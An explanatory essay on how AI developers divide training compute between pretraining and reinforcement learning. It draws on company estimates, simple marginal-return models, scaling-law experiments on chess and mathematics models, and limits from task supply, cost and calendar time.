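If SemiAnalysis is right, post-training takes 55 of every 62 units of training compute at OpenAI and Anthropic, or 89%. But whether a new Claude or GPT model is mostly a product of RL depends on how much of the pretraining and post-training compute goes into the final run.

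Suppose a company has 100 units of chip time and divides it as in the last quarter shown in the chart, with 7 units for pretraining and 55 for post-training. Suppose also that it releases one model, all the post-training is RL, and chips run at 30% utilisation in pretraining and 10% in RL. The table gives three ways the company might divide its final run.

| Final pretraining run | Final RL run | Final runs as a share of R&D | RL's share of the model's chip time | RL's share of the model's FLOP |
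|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 3 units | 11% | 43% | 20% |
| 2.2 units | 5.5 units | 12% | 71% | 45% |
| 1 unit | 6 units | 11% | 86% | 67% |

In the first row, RL experiments and supporting work take most of the R&D budget, but pretraining accounts for 80% of the arithmetic used to train the released model. In the second row, each stage is split between development and the final run in roughly the same proportions as for Olmo 3, and the model's arithmetic is split almost evenly between pretraining and RL. In the third row, RL dominates on every measure. All three rows are consistent with SemiAnalysis' estimate, and in each the final runs take about a tenth of the R&D budget, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI.

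For the first row to be right, a company would have to use about 95% of its RL compute on something other than the released model's own RL run. That is possible, because trial runs, tests of new environments and specialist models all use RL compute, and a company could be working on several future models at once.

The two measures also cover different periods. A company's accounts cover a quarter or a year, whereas a model's total includes all the computing that went into it, however long ago. If OpenAI built several models on the GPT-4o base, as SemiAnalysis believes, the company's compute use included that base's pretraining only once, in or before 2024. In a quarter when the company did only RL on an old base, its pretraining share could be close to zero even if pretraining made up most of the compute behind every model it released.

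A company-wide figure is also a poor measure of self-improvement. The 55% of compute used for post-training includes fine-tuning on examples written by human experts and RL on human preferences, so learning from a model's own checked attempts must take up less than 55%. However, some of the 7% used for pretraining may go to training on text that earlier models wrote.

Two companies also don't represent the whole field. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If 55% of that had gone to post-training, OpenAI's post-training would have used about 6 to 8% of the world's supply.

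Even 7% of a very large total is enough for a very large pretraining run. Seven percent of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 is about 119,000 H100-equivalents, which could do about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at 30% utilisation. That is nearly three times the size of a frontier pretraining run in 2025. If the other 55% went to RL at 10% utilisation, it could do about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP over the same period. RL would then use almost eight times as much chip time as pretraining but do only 2.6 times as much arithmetic.

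## For a fixed budget, what split between pretraining and reinforcement learning works best?

Companies can misjudge the split, so their budgets are only indirect evidence of what works best. A more direct approach is to compare how much a model would improve with slightly more compute in each stage. If one more FLOP of RL would help more than one more FLOP of pretraining, moving compute to RL would improve the model. Returns diminish in both stages, so this advantage shrinks as compute moves, and the split is best when one more FLOP would help equally in either stage.

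### The marginal-return rule

A simple model assumes that performance rises by a fixed amount each time the compute in a stage grows tenfold:

performance = A × log(pretraining compute) + B × log(RL compute)

One more FLOP of pretraining then adds A ÷ pretraining compute, and one more FLOP of RL adds B ÷ RL compute. Setting the two equal gives:

best RL share = B ÷ (A + B)

The total budget doesn't appear in this formula, so a developer with a hundred times as much compute should still give RL the same share, unless B rises relative to A.

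If tenfold more pretraining adds 12 points to a test score and tenfold more RL adds 3, the best RL share is 3 ÷ (12 + 3), or 20%. The table shows how much the score drops with other shares.

| RL share | Points lost | Extra total budget that would make up the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.8 | 54% |
| 5% | 0.9 | 15% |
| 10% | 0.3 | 5% |
| 20% | 0 | none |
| 30% | 0.2 | 3% |
| 50% | 1.3 | 21% |
| 80% | 5.4 | 130% |

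A developer loses little by putting anywhere from 10% to 30% of its compute into RL, so it doesn't need to know A and B precisely. But a developer at 1% gains a lot by raising that share, because one more FLOP of RL adds about 25 times as much as one more FLOP of pretraining. It should therefore raise RL's share quickly to 20% and then hold it there. The industry may only have been catching up with the best share after 2024, so the rapid growth in RL's share is poor evidence that the best share is itself rising.

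Making RL more efficient doesn't change the best share in this model either. If a better algorithm makes each RL FLOP worth ten old ones, the score rises by 3 points at every split, so the best share stays at 20%. Utilisation doesn't change the best share of chip-hours. If chip-hours are the scarce resource, the developer should give RL 20% of them, which is only 8% of the FLOP when utilisation is 30% for pretraining and 10% for RL.

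Measuring A and B is the hard part. Toby Ord found in *How well does RL scale* that longer reasoning improved the first reasoning models much more than RL did directly. This would suggest that B is small, at least for answers of a fixed length.

### When the best ratio drifts

If returns are not logarithmic, the best ratio can shift steadily towards one stage as the budget grows. Suppose a model makes two kinds of error, one proportional to pretraining compute to the power −0.3 and the other to RL compute to the power −0.1. By the same marginal rule, RL compute should grow 15-fold for each tenfold increase in pretraining compute. If the best RL share starts at 10%, it reaches 28% after pretraining compute has grown a thousandfold and 58% after a millionfold, and it keeps rising towards 100%.

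RL ends up with most of the compute here even though it is the weaker method, because pretraining soon removes most of the errors it can and RL removes the rest only slowly. If performance instead grows as a power of compute with no upper limit, the stage with the larger exponent ends up with most of the compute. Knowing which stage scales better is therefore not enough to predict which way the ratio will move.

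The best ratio can also drift slowly. If frontier training compute grows fourfold a year, a thousandfold increase takes five years. A developer needs to know the best ratio for the budgets it can afford in that time.

Both stages should get some of the compute because they teach different things. RL needs a base model that sometimes succeeds, but in a software environment it can teach skills that hardly appear in existing text. Suppose A is 19 and B is 1 for the abilities that both stages improve, so RL's best share is 5%. If the skills that only RL can teach matter as much to the developer as everything else, they add a third term with a weight of 20. RL's best share is then 21 ÷ 40, or 53%, even though RL is still a poor way to improve general ability.

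### A law measured on chess models

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured the trade-off between pretraining and reinforcement learning with small language models that play chess. They chose chess because small models can play it reasonably well and software can check every move exactly. This let them vary the amount of both kinds of training, which would be far too expensive with frontier models.

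Shen and colleagues pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict the moves in human chess games from the website Lichess. They then used supervised fine-tuning to teach the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. In the reinforcement learning (RL) stage, the models solved puzzles and received a reward of 1 if every move was right and 0 otherwise. The researchers ran RL on 36 combinations of model size and amount of pretraining, covering four sizes from 20 million to 680 million parameters. For any total budget, they could compare long pretraining and a little RL with shorter pretraining and more RL.

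At small budgets, the best runs used nearly all their compute for pretraining, because extra RL didn't make up for a weaker starting model. RL's share of the FLOP in the best runs rose with the budget, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model.

Shen and colleagues then fitted a joint law to puzzles of intermediate difficulty:

success rate = f(L) + g × (log₁₀ RL compute − 20)

L is the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts human games it hasn't seen. The function f(L) gives the success rate after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, the reference point for the fit. A lower loss means a higher success rate. The rank correlation between the two strengthened from 0.93 in magnitude at 10¹⁶ FLOP of RL to 0.99 at 10²⁰, so differences in pretraining persisted through RL.

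The slope g is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute:

g = constant + b × log₁₀(pretraining tokens) + c × log₁₀(parameters)

More pretraining makes the RL curve steeper. When Shen and colleagues refitted the law, leaving out one model size at a time, b ranged from 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points. A model pretrained on ten times as many tokens therefore gained that much more from every tenfold increase in RL. The estimate for c was smaller and less stable, ranging from 0.4 to 1.4 points.

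The best RL share can rise with the budget because the loss falls more slowly as pretraining continues. This shrinks the equivalent of A, while the slope of the RL curve, which corresponds to B, grows. To find the best split, Shen and colleagues used the law to score hypothetical models at total budgets of 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ FLOP. RL's best share rose from about 20%, where the best model size was 50 million parameters, to about 28%, where it was 680 million. As in the simple model, the predicted success rate changed little near the optimum, but the whole range of nearly optimal shares moved upwards.

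The law's predictions were typically off by about 2 percentage points for runs left out of the fit. When Shen and colleagues left out every run of the 680-million-parameter model, the error for that model was nearly 5 points. Predictions for still larger models are presumably at least that uncertain.

They also checked part of the law on mathematics. They pretrained a language model with about a billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text, and ran fine-tuning and RL from 14 points during pretraining. Again, lower pretraining loss predicted better results after RL, and more pretraining tokens made the RL curve steeper. This is encouraging because the model worked with ordinary language. But they used only one model size and didn't calculate the best split, so only the chess results support the claim that RL's share should rise.

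The shares are also measured in FLOP rather than chip-hours. If RL runs at a third of pretraining's utilisation and chip-hours are scarce, then at the upper end of the chess range the marginal rule suggests giving RL roughly 28% of the chip-hours, or about 11% of the FLOP.

### Why the law can't be extended to frontier budgets

A frontier pretraining run in 2025 used about 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred thousand times the largest budget in the chess calculation. The joint law can't be extrapolated that far. It adds a fixed number of percentage points for every tenfold increase in RL compute, so it eventually predicts that a model will solve more than 100% of the puzzles. Shen and colleagues present it only as a local approximation.

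They derived it from an S-shaped law that Khatri and colleagues proposed in 2025:

success rate = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (midpoint ÷ RL compute)^γ)

The start is the success rate before RL, and the ceiling is the success rate that unlimited RL would achieve. The midpoint is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and γ sets how sharply the curve rises. Near the midpoint, the curve looks almost straight on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line fits short runs well, but the curve flattens as compute increases further.

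Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, fitted a different curve to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which range from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They trained the models on mathematics problems and found that each tenfold increase in RL compute removed a constant fraction of the remaining failures:

log(failure rate) = −k × log(RL compute) + constant

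The table compares the three laws for a hypothetical model whose success rate rises from 40% to 48% after a tenfold increase in RL compute. For the S-shaped law, the 40% starting point is midway between the model's 20% success rate before any RL and its 60% ceiling.

| RL compute | Straight line | Constant fraction of failures | S-shaped with a 60% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
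| 10 | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 64% | 61% | 57% |
| 1,000,000 | 88% | 75% | 60% |
| 100,000,000 | 104% | 81% | 60% |

The predictions stay within seven points of each other up to a thousandfold increase, and measurement noise could easily hide that difference. At a millionfold increase, they imply very different values for more RL. Experiments over a short range therefore provide little evidence about the best split at the frontier.

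If the S-shaped law is right, the best share of compute for RL on a fixed set of tasks should rise while the curve is steep and fall once it flattens. There were signs of this in chess, where the 200- and 680-million-parameter models quickly approached their limits on the easiest puzzles and gained little there from further RL. To keep RL useful, the developer has to find harder tasks or raise the performance limit.

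More pretraining seems to raise the ceiling on the performance RL can reach. Shen and colleagues could fit the S-shaped law only to the 20-million-parameter model, because the larger ones would have needed about ten times more RL to level off. Across ten runs of that model, the estimated ceiling ranged from 12% to 47%, and it was higher for versions with lower pretraining loss. A developer who stopped pretraining early could not have made up the difference with RL.

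In Tan and colleagues' experiments, larger models generally learned more from the same RL compute, but the advantage levelled off beyond 32 billion parameters. At first the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the 72-billion one for the same compute, because it could take more training steps. The same form of law fitted Meta's Llama 3 models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. None of these experiments varied the amount of pretraining while holding everything else fixed, so they help estimate B but not A.

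B also depends on the test. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, RL on mathematics improved performance on various unseen mathematics tests, but it brought only marginal gains in coding and science and made larger models worse at logic puzzles. Suppose A is 12 on every test, while B is 8 in mathematics and 1 elsewhere. A developer who cares only about mathematics should give RL 40% of the compute. One who gives mathematics half the weight should use the average B of 4.5 and give RL 27%. A larger RL share for a narrower goal fits the large shares that Cursor reported for its coding models.

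Both coefficients can shrink together. *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) trained more than 100 models of up to 4 billion parameters, varying the compute in each stage. After fine-tuning, a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on 20 billion tokens scored 8% on mathematics tests, using the most common of 16 answers. With 80 billion tokens it scored 15%, and with 320 billion only 17%. Adding RL improved the results at each level, but they also rose little after 80 billion tokens. Accuracy also levelled off after 8 to 16 RL passes over the problems. If both stages flatten at a similar rate, the best ratio hardly changes as the budget grows, but each increase in compute improves the results less.

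The kind of pretraining mattered too. Qi and colleagues gave some models an extra stage of pretraining on mathematical text before fine-tuning. Without this stage, models sometimes performed worse after RL than after fine-tuning alone, and the gain from RL tended to grow with the amount of mathematical text. A developer deciding between more pretraining and more RL may therefore get better results by changing the pretraining data.

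### Does RL create abilities or only sharpen them?

For chess puzzles, the best split depends on how many attempts the model gets. RL steadily raised the chance of solving a puzzle in one attempt. For the larger models, RL hardly changed the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, and sometimes lowered it. Using compute for additional pretraining often raised that chance more than using the same amount for RL.

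The two scores can easily move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves each of two puzzles 10% of the time. Its average success rate is 10%, and it has an 81% chance of solving each puzzle at least once in 16 attempts. If RL raises the success rate on one puzzle to 90% and lowers it to zero on the other, the average rises to 45%, but the score for 16 attempts falls to about 50% because the model can now solve only one of the two puzzles.

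Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that base models, given enough attempts, matched or beat their RL-trained versions. They argued that RL mainly makes a model more likely to produce answers it already favored. If they are right, pretraining should get a larger share of the compute than it would if RL could create new abilities.

Shen and colleagues compared the probabilities that a 50-million-parameter chess model gave to each legal move before and after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it more often brought a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred. In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model put about 95% of its probability on a wrong move, and after 750 steps of RL it ranked the correct move first.

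Simple sharpening, which raises every probability to the same power and rescales the results, accounted for only about 17% of the overall difference that RL made, so RL did more than exaggerate existing preferences. But making a rare move more likely is not quite the same as creating an ability. A move with a 4% probability would appear at least once in about half of all sets of 16 attempts, so the model could already find it with enough tries.

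After RL, the models' written-out continuations also included more alternatives and better moves, but the maximum search depth hardly changed. The models still struggled to find continuations of more than five moves. Better selection among candidates would explain much of the gain in single attempts.

EvoLM provides further evidence for sharpening. Beyond four passes over the RL problems, the model became considerably less likely to solve a problem at least once in 16 attempts, but on the problems it could solve, its proportion of correct answers kept rising. Qi and colleagues concluded that RL was mostly making the model more confident in answers it could already produce.

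The chess models and the EvoLM models were all fine-tuned before RL, which could explain why their scores for many attempts improved so little. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* tested RL with and without this step, using a 1-billion-parameter model and grade-school mathematics problems. When RL followed fine-tuning on worked solutions, the single-attempt score rose but the score for 32 attempts fell. When RL started directly from the base model, both scores rose. Fine-tuning may narrow the range of solutions that the model tries, leaving RL less to explore.

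Fine-tuning before RL can't be the whole explanation, because Cursor also fine-tuned Composer 2 before RL and the model still improved on both kinds of score. The amount of fine-tuning, the variety of tasks and the size of the model may all matter, and no large-scale experiment has separated their effects.

A developer also has to decide whether it cares more about a model's score on a single attempt or its score over many attempts. A model that succeeds once in 16 attempts is useful if users can test each answer, as programmers often can, but a person asking for medical information needs the first answer to be right. The score over many attempts also matters during training, because extra pretraining that makes rare successes more common gives a later RL run more correct answers to reinforce.

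### Starting RL before pretraining ends

A developer must decide when to switch from pretraining to RL, as well as how much compute to give each. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* tested how early RL can work by starting it from several points in a 1-billion-parameter model's pretraining, which covered 50 billion tokens in all. After 4 billion tokens, RL raised the model's single-attempt score on grade-school problems from about 2% to about 18%. From about 10 billion tokens onward, RL alone did as well as fine-tuning followed by RL.

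The earliest runs were unreliable. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs improved a great deal while others with a different random seed didn't improve at all. The 18% comes from a successful run. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* also reports that the reward during training looked nearly the same in good and bad runs, so a developer watching only that reward could continue a failing run for a long time without noticing.

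On harder competition problems, RL raised scores by 5 to 10 points but still scored below fine-tuning. After 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning were added to pretraining, RL matched fine-tuning. Making the model four times larger raised its scores before and after RL but didn't increase the gain from RL. This resembles the chess result that pretraining tokens affect the slope of the RL curve more than model size does.

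*RL Excursions* shows that a lightly pretrained model can learn from RL, but not that a developer should stop pretraining at that point. The study ran each method until improvement stopped, without holding total compute constant. Its results therefore don't conflict with the chess experiments, where starting RL from a weakly pretrained model was a poor use of a fixed budget.

Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, so a model taken from the middle of a long run hasn't had that final stage. Qi and colleagues compared these unfinished models with others that had completed a shorter run on the same number of tokens. At 40 billion tokens, the unfinished model solved 9% of the easiest competition problems in 16 attempts, and the finished one 18%. *RL Excursions*, which used unfinished models, may therefore understate how well RL works after a short but complete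 pretraining run. Shen and colleagues avoided the problem in their mathematics test by lowering the learning rate separately for each starting point.

Pretraining and RL may not need to run in sequence. *RL Excursions* also reports a method that, at each step, averages the weight updates from RL and from fine-tuning on worked solutions. It had the best score for 32 attempts among methods that used one worked solution per problem, and it did better than fine-tuning followed by RL. If a similar mixture worked throughout pretraining, the developer would adjust the proportions continuously, and the best ratio could change during training.

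### When the model also has to serve customers

So far the budget has covered only training, but model size also affects the cost of serving customers. Reiner Pope, chief executive of the chip start-up MatX, included that cost in a blackboard lecture for Dwarkesh Patel, a MatX investor. Pope used the rule of thumb that a developer should spend about equally on pretraining, RL and serving.

Pretraining takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, and serving takes about 2. Pope told Patel that RL takes between 2 and 6, depending on how many of the rollouts the developer trains on, and that generating text uses chips only about 30% as efficiently as training does. All three amounts of compute are proportional to the number of active parameters, so that number cancels when they are set equal. Pope concluded that pretraining, RL and serving should each use roughly the same number of tokens.

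The figure for RL is lower if we count 8 FLOP per RL token, which covers generating every rollout and training on it. If RL also runs at a third of pretraining's utilisation, each RL token takes as much chip time as four pretraining tokens, so an equal split of chip time gives a quarter as many RL tokens as pretraining tokens. A serving token takes about as much chip time as a pretraining token, which agrees with Pope.

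Pope then estimated how much data a frontier model should be trained on. He guessed that a model serves 50 million tokens a second and is replaced after two months, which comes to roughly 200 trillion tokens. Patel had heard that a frontier model was trained on 150 trillion, though he had no good source for it. Pope also guessed that such a model has about 100 billion active parameters. Under the Chinchilla rule, a 2022 result on how to get the lowest loss from a fixed pretraining budget, a model that size would be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 2 trillion tokens. Pope's estimate is about a hundred times higher.

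Developers go so far beyond the Chinchilla rule because a smaller model takes less compute every time someone uses it. Near the Chinchilla optimum, making a model 1% smaller requires about 1% more pretraining tokens to keep the same quality, so pretraining compute stays about the same while serving compute falls by 1%. As the model shrinks further, each additional 1% requires a larger increase in tokens. The developer should stop shrinking the model when the next reduction would add as much pretraining compute as it saves in serving. RL is another reason to use a smaller model, since generating rollouts also takes less compute.

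Spending on pretraining and serving should be equal only if, at that stopping point, a 1% smaller model needs 2% more tokens. If it needs 1.5% more, the developer should spend twice as much on pretraining as on serving. Likewise, equal spending on pretraining and RL is best in the simple model only if A equals B. Pope offered the rule as a heuristic and didn't measure either relationship. If the rule holds, RL takes half of the training chip time and, at a third of pretraining's utilisation, a quarter of the training FLOP.

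Shen and colleagues' best chess models stayed close to the Chinchilla allocation because their budget didn't include serving. But they also found that more pretraining tokens steepen the RL curve, which gives some support to pretraining small models for longer. So does a comparison in EvoLM between two models with equal pretraining compute. After RL, a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on 320 billion tokens solved 20% of the mathematics problems, while a 4-billion-parameter model pretrained on 80 billion solved 16%.

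EvoLM's models gained little from general pretraining beyond 80 to 160 tokens per parameter, far below the roughly 2,000 that Pope's estimate implies. Larger models with better data may keep improving beyond that point, but if they don't, a developer would do better to train a larger model and accept a higher cost per token. Pope also noted that a developer should plan for fewer serving tokens if the finished model might not be good enough to sell.

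## What could stop the share of reinforcement learning from growing?

Extra RL may improve models too little, developers may run short of good tasks, and long tasks take time that extra chips can't shorten. Calculations of the best split leave out these limits because they assume that a developer can do as much useful RL as it wants. Larger data centres may also make pretraining attractive again, although the supply of human text limits how far pretraining can grow.

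### Diminishing returns

A reasoning model can outscore its predecessor because RL taught it to reason better or because it writes much longer answers. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord separates the two effects by comparing Anthropic's reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.6 Sonnet, the older model it was probably built from. He fits a trend line to the reasoning model's scores at different answer lengths, measured in tokens. At the older model's answer length, the line is only slightly above the older model's score, and that gap is the direct gain from RL. The rest of the improvement comes from writing up to 30 times as many tokens. On hard mathematics problems, the direct gain was 6 percentage points and longer answers added 28. On mock AIME exams, the direct gain was 4 points and longer answers added 45.

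This understates RL's contribution a little, since the older model couldn't have made good use of 30 times as many tokens. But the distinction matters to a company because it pays for RL once, while it pays for long answers every time someone uses the model.

Ord estimated the gains from further RL using two charts that OpenAI published with o1. When the model used 100 times as much compute to answer, its AIME score rose from about 20% to 80%. When OpenAI used 100 times as much compute for RL, the score rose only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in RL compute therefore raised the score roughly half as much, so going from 20% to 80% through RL takes about a 10,000-fold increase. In a later chart covering o1 and o3, the score rose from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute, which fits this estimate.

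Jones (2021) and Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) estimated that a 100-fold increase in training compute improves performance about as much as a 1,000-fold increase in the compute used for answering. If RL compute must grow by twice as many factors of ten as answering compute for the same gain, RL needs a millionfold increase to match a 100-fold increase in pretraining, which is roughly the increase from one whole-number GPT version to the next.

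Ord thinks the industry had increased RL compute about a millionfold by November 2025 while at most doubling the total cost of training, because RL started from almost nothing. But once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total cost by 5.5. He expected 10 or 100 times as much RL to bring one or two more jumps in reasoning ability, after which gains would no longer be cheap.

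The millionfold figure is sensitive to small errors in the slopes, because they change the exponent. If a better method made the RL line twice as steep, the increase needed would be a thousandfold (10³) instead of a millionfold (10⁶). Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives reasons to expect steeper lines. In experiments far smaller than o1, an improved recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on RL while it was a tiny part of training costs, and companies have since built better and more varied tasks. Much of the later effort went into new domains, where gains wouldn't show up on a mathematics test.

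Epoch AI also objects that Ord reads his slopes from very few points on charts without numbers on the compute axis. Ord partly answers this by reproducing a version of the o1 charts with relative numbers, which confirms the 100-fold range. His check against GPT-5 is weaker because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much RL the model had. GPT-5 needs about a third as many tokens as o3 for the same score on two tests, which fits his rule if it had ten times as much RL as o3.

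Rollout length may explain part of the shallow slope. During the training of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, answers grew roughly linearly, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps. If length keeps growing like this, total compute rises with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times as much compute allows only ten times as many steps. A developer who kept answers short could get more updates from the same compute, but might have to give up harder tasks.

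Even if Ord's slopes are right, RL's best share of compute could be well above a few percent. If returns are logarithmic, the slopes imply that a tenfold increase in pretraining compute is worth three times as much as a tenfold increase in RL compute, which makes RL's best share 25%. If RL's slope were twice as steep, its best share would be 40%. Poor returns could therefore stop RL's share from rising much further without pushing it back to its 2024 level.

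Evidence from 2026 supports the part of the forecast about gains that take little compute. Cursor's own training compute, for example, grew more slowly once it exceeded the base model's. The idea that further progress would depend mainly on longer answers looks weaker. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December, at around a third of the cost. By Ord's rule, a saving that large would take roughly 80 times as much RL. OpenAI may have used that much, but better tasks, distillation or a stronger base model could also explain the saving.

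Falling costs also make RL more worthwhile. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. At the tenfold rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. A developer can therefore justify using RL to teach a model long tasks, even if few customers can afford them at first.

No leading company has published an RL training curve for a closed model released in 2026, so Ord's slope can't be tested directly on current models. Curves from smaller models aren't always a good substitute. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted two common types of scaling curve and found that how well the curves predicted later performance depended on the mixture of training problems and on the test.

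### The supply of tasks

Pretraining could draw on the existing internet, but developers have to build most RL tasks. Demand for these tasks has grown at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), an executive there said that RL made up more than half of the company's training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. These figures are shares of Scale AI's work, not of compute. Its remaining customers may also not be typical, because several AI companies stopped hiring it after Meta took a large stake in it, according to SemiAnalysis.

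Barber and Denain gathered prices from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers.

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Simple copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| Close copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Exclusive use | 4 to 5 times the shared price |

Reinforcement learning tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each, which is low compared with the cost of compute. At those prices, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, while a projection for OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2026 was about $19 billion.

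A single RL task can use a lot of compute. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) suppose that a model attempts a task 64 times and writes 500,000 tokens each time. At $15 per million tokens, one training run uses $480 of compute on that task, and five runs use $2,400. On those figures, $1 billion of tasks would support between $1.2 billion and $12 billion of RL compute. The $15 is the retail price of Grok 4's output, which they argue is the right measure because the developer could have sold the same capacity to customers. Running the chips would cost less. They run Mechanize, which sells environments, so they have an interest in persuading buyers to spend more.

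Erdil and colleagues expected AI companies to pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year, because it makes little sense to train an expensive model on poor tasks. Barber and Denain found that prices were mostly lower.

Maintaining the quality of training tasks seems to be harder than finding money or experts. An environment founder told Barber and Denain that the hard part was managing experts and checking their work. A contractor may use a language model to write the tasks, and many of the copied websites used for training have too many bugs to be useful. Developers also need harder tasks as models improve. They want a model to succeed at a task at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, and may drop the task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time.

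Automating the creation of training tasks helps most with coding. SemiAnalysis describes the SWE-rebench pipeline, which started with 450,000 proposed changes to public software projects. It kept only changes that resolved a described problem and came with tests that failed before the change and passed afterwards. This left 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5% of the proposals. Another method uses a language model to insert bugs into working programs, which produces many more tasks but less realistic ones. Few other kinds of work have such a large public record of problems and checked solutions.

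### Tasks that can't be repeated

Computer use, such as ordering something from a website, is easy to check but has improved more slowly than coding. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that a good RL task must also be "grindable", meaning that many copies of the model can attempt it in parallel from the same starting point. A developer can give a thousand copies of a model identical copies of a software project, but can't send them all through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon will detect and block them.

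Copies of websites avoid this problem, and better coding models may soon build them cheaply. Patel notes that rebuilding a whole application would also be a good coding task for RL. He acknowledges other reasons for slow progress in computer use, including the shortage of good visual data in pretraining and how much context video takes up.

A developer can't copy an election, a court case or a new business in the same way. The result may come years after the important decisions, and nobody can rerun the events to find out which ones mattered. RL that needs thousands of attempts isn't practical for such tasks. Patel concludes that models will need to learn from far fewer examples, and suggests they learn from their work for customers. If they did, some of the compute used to serve customers would also produce training data, which would make RL's share harder to define.

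Laboratory science falls between coding and elections. SemiAnalysis estimates that one biological experiment costs hundreds to thousands of dollars. At $1,000 each, 64 attempts would cost $64,000, compared with $480 of compute for the long software task above. RL could become very important in biology without using a large share of anyone's compute, because most of the money would go to equipment and materials.

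### Limits set by the calendar

Extra chips can generate more rollouts at once, but they can't make one long rollout finish much sooner. SemiAnalysis notes that running many rollouts at once on the same chips slows each one down, so a developer who wants faster rollouts has to use the chips less efficiently.

In comments on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, one reader asks whether training for the extreme case of month-long work would need an environment that runs for a month. Another guesses that companies want about 100 steps of RL. These remarks are not measurements, but the arithmetic shows how quickly training time grows as tasks get longer. The table assumes that each round of updates waits for new rollouts. Its last column instead allows eight rounds during one rollout, because Microsoft AI accepted rollouts up to eight weight transfers old.

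| Time for one rollout | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds | 1,000 rounds with overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 minutes | 6.5 days | 65 days | 8 days |
| 1 day | 100 days | 2.7 years | 125 days |
| 1 week | 1.9 years | 19 years | 2.4 years |
| 30 days | 8 years | 82 years | 10 years |

The first row uses Microsoft AI's median time for a software task, so current tasks fit within a normal development schedule if the rounds overlap. Tasks that take a week would fit only if a few dozen rounds were enough.

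A model can do a month of human work in less than a month because it writes code and reads documents much faster than a person. Tasks are harder to speed up when the model has to wait for something outside the computer, such as a cell culture to grow or a customer to reply.

Developers can save time by updating a model's weights partway through a long rollout. SemiAnalysis says these in-flight updates can double the number of weight updates in a given time. Developers can also divide a long task into parts and grade each one, or train specialist models for different domains in parallel and distil them into one model. Training specialists in parallel increases the total RL compute a company can use in a month, but it doesn't shorten training on the longest tasks.

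If calendar time limits an RL run, the company may have chips that the run can't use well. It could use them to pretrain the next base model, which would lower RL's share of training compute even if more RL would have helped.

### Narrow transfer and wasted rollouts

Developers hope that training on enough tasks will produce general skills, such as recovering from mistakes or making progress on a vague assignment, but the results so far are mixed. Scale AI's Chetan Rane told Kantrowitz that some generalisation happens but has "fundamental limitations". An environment founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but improve other abilities less, and another interviewee thought demand for such tasks might be shrinking.

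Cheng and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both models got better at mathematics, but on many other tests one improved while the other got worse. On a reasoning task called BoxNet, for example, Qwen's score on a single attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, while Gemma's fell. Adding 5,000 coding problems improved Qwen's coding but not all of its other skills.

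To find out why, they compared Qwen's solutions to 240 questions before and after RL. The average number of different approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the original model used three approaches in 16 attempts, while the trained model used binary search every time. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach that hadn't appeared in the original model's attempts at the same question.

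Cheng and colleagues use a mathematical model to explain why RL helps on some new tasks and hurts on others. In their model, RL strengthens the approaches that worked on similar training problems. Performance on a new task improves if one of those approaches solves it, and falls if the task needs an approach that training made less likely. Fine-tuning on written solutions reinforces only the approaches in those solutions, and in their experiments it generally caused more forgetting than RL. After fine-tuning, Gemma got worse on every kind of test outside mathematics. RL's narrow transfer is therefore a poor reason to replace it with more fine-tuning.

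Training can also transfer more widely. SemiAnalysis points out that OpenAI's o3 could identify where a photograph was taken, although OpenAI hadn't explicitly trained it to do this. The model combined skills it already had, such as zooming in on an image and reasoning about what it found.

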